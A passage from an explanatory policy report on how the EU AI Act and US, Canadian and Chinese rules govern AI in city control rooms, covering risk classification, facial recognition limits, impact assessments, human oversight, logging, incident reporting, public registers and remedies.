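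A small change can make such a system high-risk, because that category includes software that infers emotions or intentions from people's faces, voices or movements. A camera that flags a fighting stance is not high-risk, but one that analyses posture, gait and faces to judge whether someone is likely to start a fight is. A system that sends guards to the part of a concert where the audience's mood seems to be turning aggressive is also high-risk. Operators in the control room might see much the same alert whether or not the software is high-risk.

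| City-brain function | Classification in the Commission's draft | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls or recommending an ambulance | High-risk | An exemption for preparatory work |
| Transcribing emergency calls | Not high-risk | Rating the caller's urgency as well |
| Changing traffic lights | High-risk for a designated operator, if the AI is a safety component | The supplier's stated purpose, or good backups |
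| Analysing traffic without changing the lights | Not high-risk | Direct control of the lights |
| Flagging gunshots, fights or abandoned bags | Not high-risk | Identifying or profiling people, or inferring their emotions |

A city brain makes the table harder to apply because it connects these functions. The European Commission would treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and would do the same for AI agents that work together. A crash detector that only alerts the traffic desk may be outside the high-risk rules. But if its score also helps decide which patient gets the next ambulance, the detector and the dispatch software probably count as one high-risk system.

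The result fits the evidence on dispatch better than the evidence on public-order alerts, which are often wrong and can bring armed police to people who have done nothing. The Commission reasons that these detectors analyse sounds, objects or movements and don't assess a particular person. This is accurate about the software, but much of the danger comes from how officers respond.

### Limits on live facial recognition

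The AI Act is much stricter about software that identifies people from a distance. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live biometric identification in public places except to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

Even then, the country must have passed a law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. Police also can't make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the match.

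These limits apply to a city's police force today. They don't cover software that counts a crowd or spots a bag, because it doesn't identify anyone. Searching recorded video for a face is generally high-risk rather than banned, and has its own approval rules from December 2027. A platform that stores all its video could therefore let police reconstruct someone's movements a few hours later under looser rules than those for a live search.

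China's Personal Information Protection Law is less restrictive. It requires that cameras and identification equipment in public places be necessary for public security and be marked with clear signs, but it does not require a judge to approve each search.

### Assessing the impact

The AI Act will require public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must cover who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. A city dispatch centre will have to do this, but a traffic department will not, because the Act exempts critical infrastructure from the requirement.

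The exemption leaves a gap, since signal timing can treat people unfairly without endangering anyone. An assessment could usefully examine who faces long waits like those of the pedestrians in Mushkani's simulation. European data protection law partly fills the gap by requiring an assessment for large-scale monitoring of public places, which covers most camera networks. However, it focuses on how personal data is handled rather than on waiting times.

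The US memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a questionnaire to place each system at one of four impact levels, with stricter rules at higher levels. It covers administrative decisions about people and businesses, so it would not apply to traffic signals even if the federal government ran them. In China, state bodies must assess automated decisions that use personal information and keep the assessment results for three years.

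Surveillance ordinances like Seattle's give an assessment more force, because the city council has to approve the technology. New York's equivalent law, which covers its police, requires published reports but no vote. The weakness of both laws is that they apply only to technology that meets their definition of surveillance. Seattle, for example, never assessed its emergency-call AI under its ordinance, although the software analysed callers' voices.

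A good result before launch can also be misleading. Amsterdam tested Smart Check, which flagged welfare applications for fraud investigation, and adjusted the training data after finding bias. In a pilot between June and August 2023, the bias reversed. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that women and Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city dropped the system that November. The assessment worked because the city repeated it on live cases and was willing to act on the result.

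### Naming a supervisor and allowing a stop

The AI Act divides oversight between the supplier and the user. The supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and ignore or reverse its output. The system must have a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The supplier must also enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias, a term few laws use.

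The city, as the user, must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to supervise the system. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if the city has reason to think that normal use creates a serious risk. These duties are more demanding than a promise to keep "a human in the loop" because they make the city responsible for the supervisor's skills and powers.

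But the Act doesn't limit how many alerts one person may supervise or specify how long a proper check takes. A city could appoint a well-trained engineer to watch 300 junctions in veto mode and argue that it had complied. The missing technical standards could help, for instance by requiring suppliers to state how much time an operator needs to review each type of decision.

A stop button is of little use without a practised fallback, but the AI Act does not require drills. Organisations designated as critical must plan for continuity under a separate EU directive, which lists exercises among the measures they should consider. A city could use those exercises to practise switching off the AI.

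The omnibus weakened the duty to train supervisors. The original Act required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. The duty still matters to control rooms because it already applies and covers every AI system, including gunshot and crowd detectors, though an afternoon's presentation would probably satisfy it.

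The US memorandum M-25-21 requires trained operators, human oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements for existing high-impact AI, and must stop using systems that don't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. Canada goes further at its two highest impact levels by requiring a person to make the final decision, which would be unworkable for traffic signals that change every two minutes.

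The UN toolbox best describes what human oversight requires. By MoveTheNeedle.news' account, officials need enough understanding to question an output, time to consider it and authority to depart from it. The binding laws mostly omit the need for time. Mushkani proposes that a civic board have the power to pause a running system. None of these laws grants that power, although a council with a surveillance ordinance can refuse or withdraw its approval.

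### Keeping logs and reporting incidents

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both the supplier and the city must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the logs are stored in the supplier's cloud, the city may control few of them, so its contract should guarantee access.

These logs may not contain everything an auditor needs. The Act's logging rules mainly cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system. They do not expressly require a city to record what was on the operator's screen, how long the operator took or what the ambulance crew found. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since some cases come to light much later. The 2019 warning about Seattle's emergency-call AI became public after seven years.

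If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the supplier must report it to the national authority. The deadline is usually 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A city that discovers such an incident must immediately tell the supplier, and then the authority.

The Act's duty to report incidents probably has no practical effect before December 2027. The omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains this duty, but the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems doesn't apply until that date.

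Even after that date, many useful reports will be missing. If dispatch software sends the wrong ambulance but a dispatcher notices and the patient recovers, nobody has to report it, because no serious harm occurred. A fault that leaves a district's signals flashing for six hours may not have to be reported either, because the disruption may be serious but is hardly irreversible. The duty also applies only if someone connects the AI to the harm. A supplier facing the same uncertainty about deaths as in London in 1992 may conclude that it has nothing to report.

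### Telling the public

Public bodies in the EU will have to register their use of most high-risk AI systems in a database, and will not be allowed to use a system that the supplier has failed to register. Emergency-call software will appear in the public section of the database, and police systems in a restricted section. AI systems for critical infrastructure are registered only at national level, so residents may not be able to look up the AI that runs their traffic lights.

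Suppliers that use the exemption for narrow or preparatory work must still register the system. The omnibus shortened the registration form, but the European Parliament and Council kept the duty to document why the exemption applies. National authorities can ask to see that reasoning. These duties are a useful safeguard because without them nobody outside the supplier would know that it had exempted its own product.

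Some cities began disclosing their AI systems before the law required it. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public AI registers in 2020 that describe each system's purpose, data and human oversight. MoveTheNeedle.news lists a parking and streets bot, a rental-housing chatbot and a library assistant among Helsinki's current entries. On 27 October 2026, Helsinki added guidance that requires its services to disclose AI use whenever it affects the service a customer receives, the handling of their case or what the city publishes.

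A register of this kind gives residents a name to contact. Chatbots are easy to disclose because users are already talking to them, but drivers can't tell which software chose a red light, and callers can't tell that AI is scoring the conversation. Registers would help most with these less visible systems, but official registers are most likely to restrict information about them or leave them out.

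### Giving people a remedy

Anyone who thinks a supplier or a city has broken the AI Act can complain to the national authority. From December 2027, people will also have a right to an explanation when a decision based on high-risk AI significantly affects them. A caller whom the software sent to a slower service could plausibly use this right, but someone harmed by a traffic-signal decision could not, because the Act again exempts critical infrastructure.

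M-25-21 requires federal agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Canada's directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision. China's privacy law lets people refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on them. Hangzhou's city brain regulation provides for offline services alongside digital ones, as well as channels for redress.

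These remedies suit decisions sent by letter, such as a fine or a refused benefit, but do little for a patient in an emergency, who needs the error corrected within minutes. Mushkani cites the criticism that rights-based rules often promise broad protection but give people little they can enforce in court once a system is running. For a city brain, this is partly a problem of evidence, because without the log a family could not show that software had influenced the choice of ambulance.

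In March 2024, the newsroom The Markup found that New York's MyCity chatbot wrongly told businesses they could keep employees' tips and refuse cash. The city pointed to its disclaimers, but a warning was not enough, because business owners could spot the errors only if they already knew the law. The UN toolbox recommends a human contact for essential services and a way to complain to someone with the authority to act.

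### Whether governments comply

Like the Dutch register, British and American public records of government AI systems are incomplete. Britain made its transparency standard mandatory for central departments in early 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 15 of 20 federal agencies had gaps or errors in their AI inventories.

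Canada's figures are similar but harder to interpret. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed about 300 automated tools that the federal government had used or tested. By then, departments had published fewer than two dozen impact assessments. The directive covers only certain decisions and exempts older systems, so many of the 300 tools would not have needed an assessment, and the gap does not measure how many departments broke the rule.

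None of these figures covers cities, which usually have fewer specialists and weaker obligations. A city auditor could check a local register with fairly little work by comparing it with the city's contracts. If the auditor finds 30 AI systems in the contracts and only ten of them are in the register, the register probably covers about a third of what the city uses. This method misses AI that suppliers add to existing software through an update, so the true share could be lower.

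Penalties may not improve compliance much. The AI Act leaves each country to decide whether, and how far, its authorities can fine public bodies. In a country that doesn't allow such fines, a city that ignores its duties risks an order to correct or withdraw the system and some bad publicity.

### Paperwork and the control room

A common criticism of all these frameworks is that they produce documents that never reach the people running the system. A department can complete an impact assessment, name a supervisor and publish a register entry without changing how operators work on a night shift. Completed forms can also make a flawed system look legitimate, as Green warns human oversight can.

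Good evidence supports the charge. Ontario approved faulty AI scribes despite its test results, Seattle did little about its 2019 memo, and Zhengzhou's officials did not follow their own flood plans in time.

Later checks on an AI system depend on its paperwork. The Seattle memo strengthened the case for suspending the AI, and a version history let Dutch inspectors date the errors in OXREC. Without a public log of alerts, nobody outside Zhengzhou's government can determine what went wrong with its smart systems.

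The reply is strongest for logs, version histories and named duties, because they record what happened and who was responsible. It is weaker for impact assessments and register entries, which mostly describe what an agency intends to do. If an agency promises only "appropriate human oversight" in a register entry, nobody can prove the claim wrong. If it wrote instead that staff would open 95% of urgent alerts within a minute, that two people on every shift could stop the AI, and that the last drill had taken four minutes, an auditor could check each claim against the log.

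No law in the table requires or forbids a city to publish figures like these. A city can require them in its next contract and add them to its register without waiting for December 2027.
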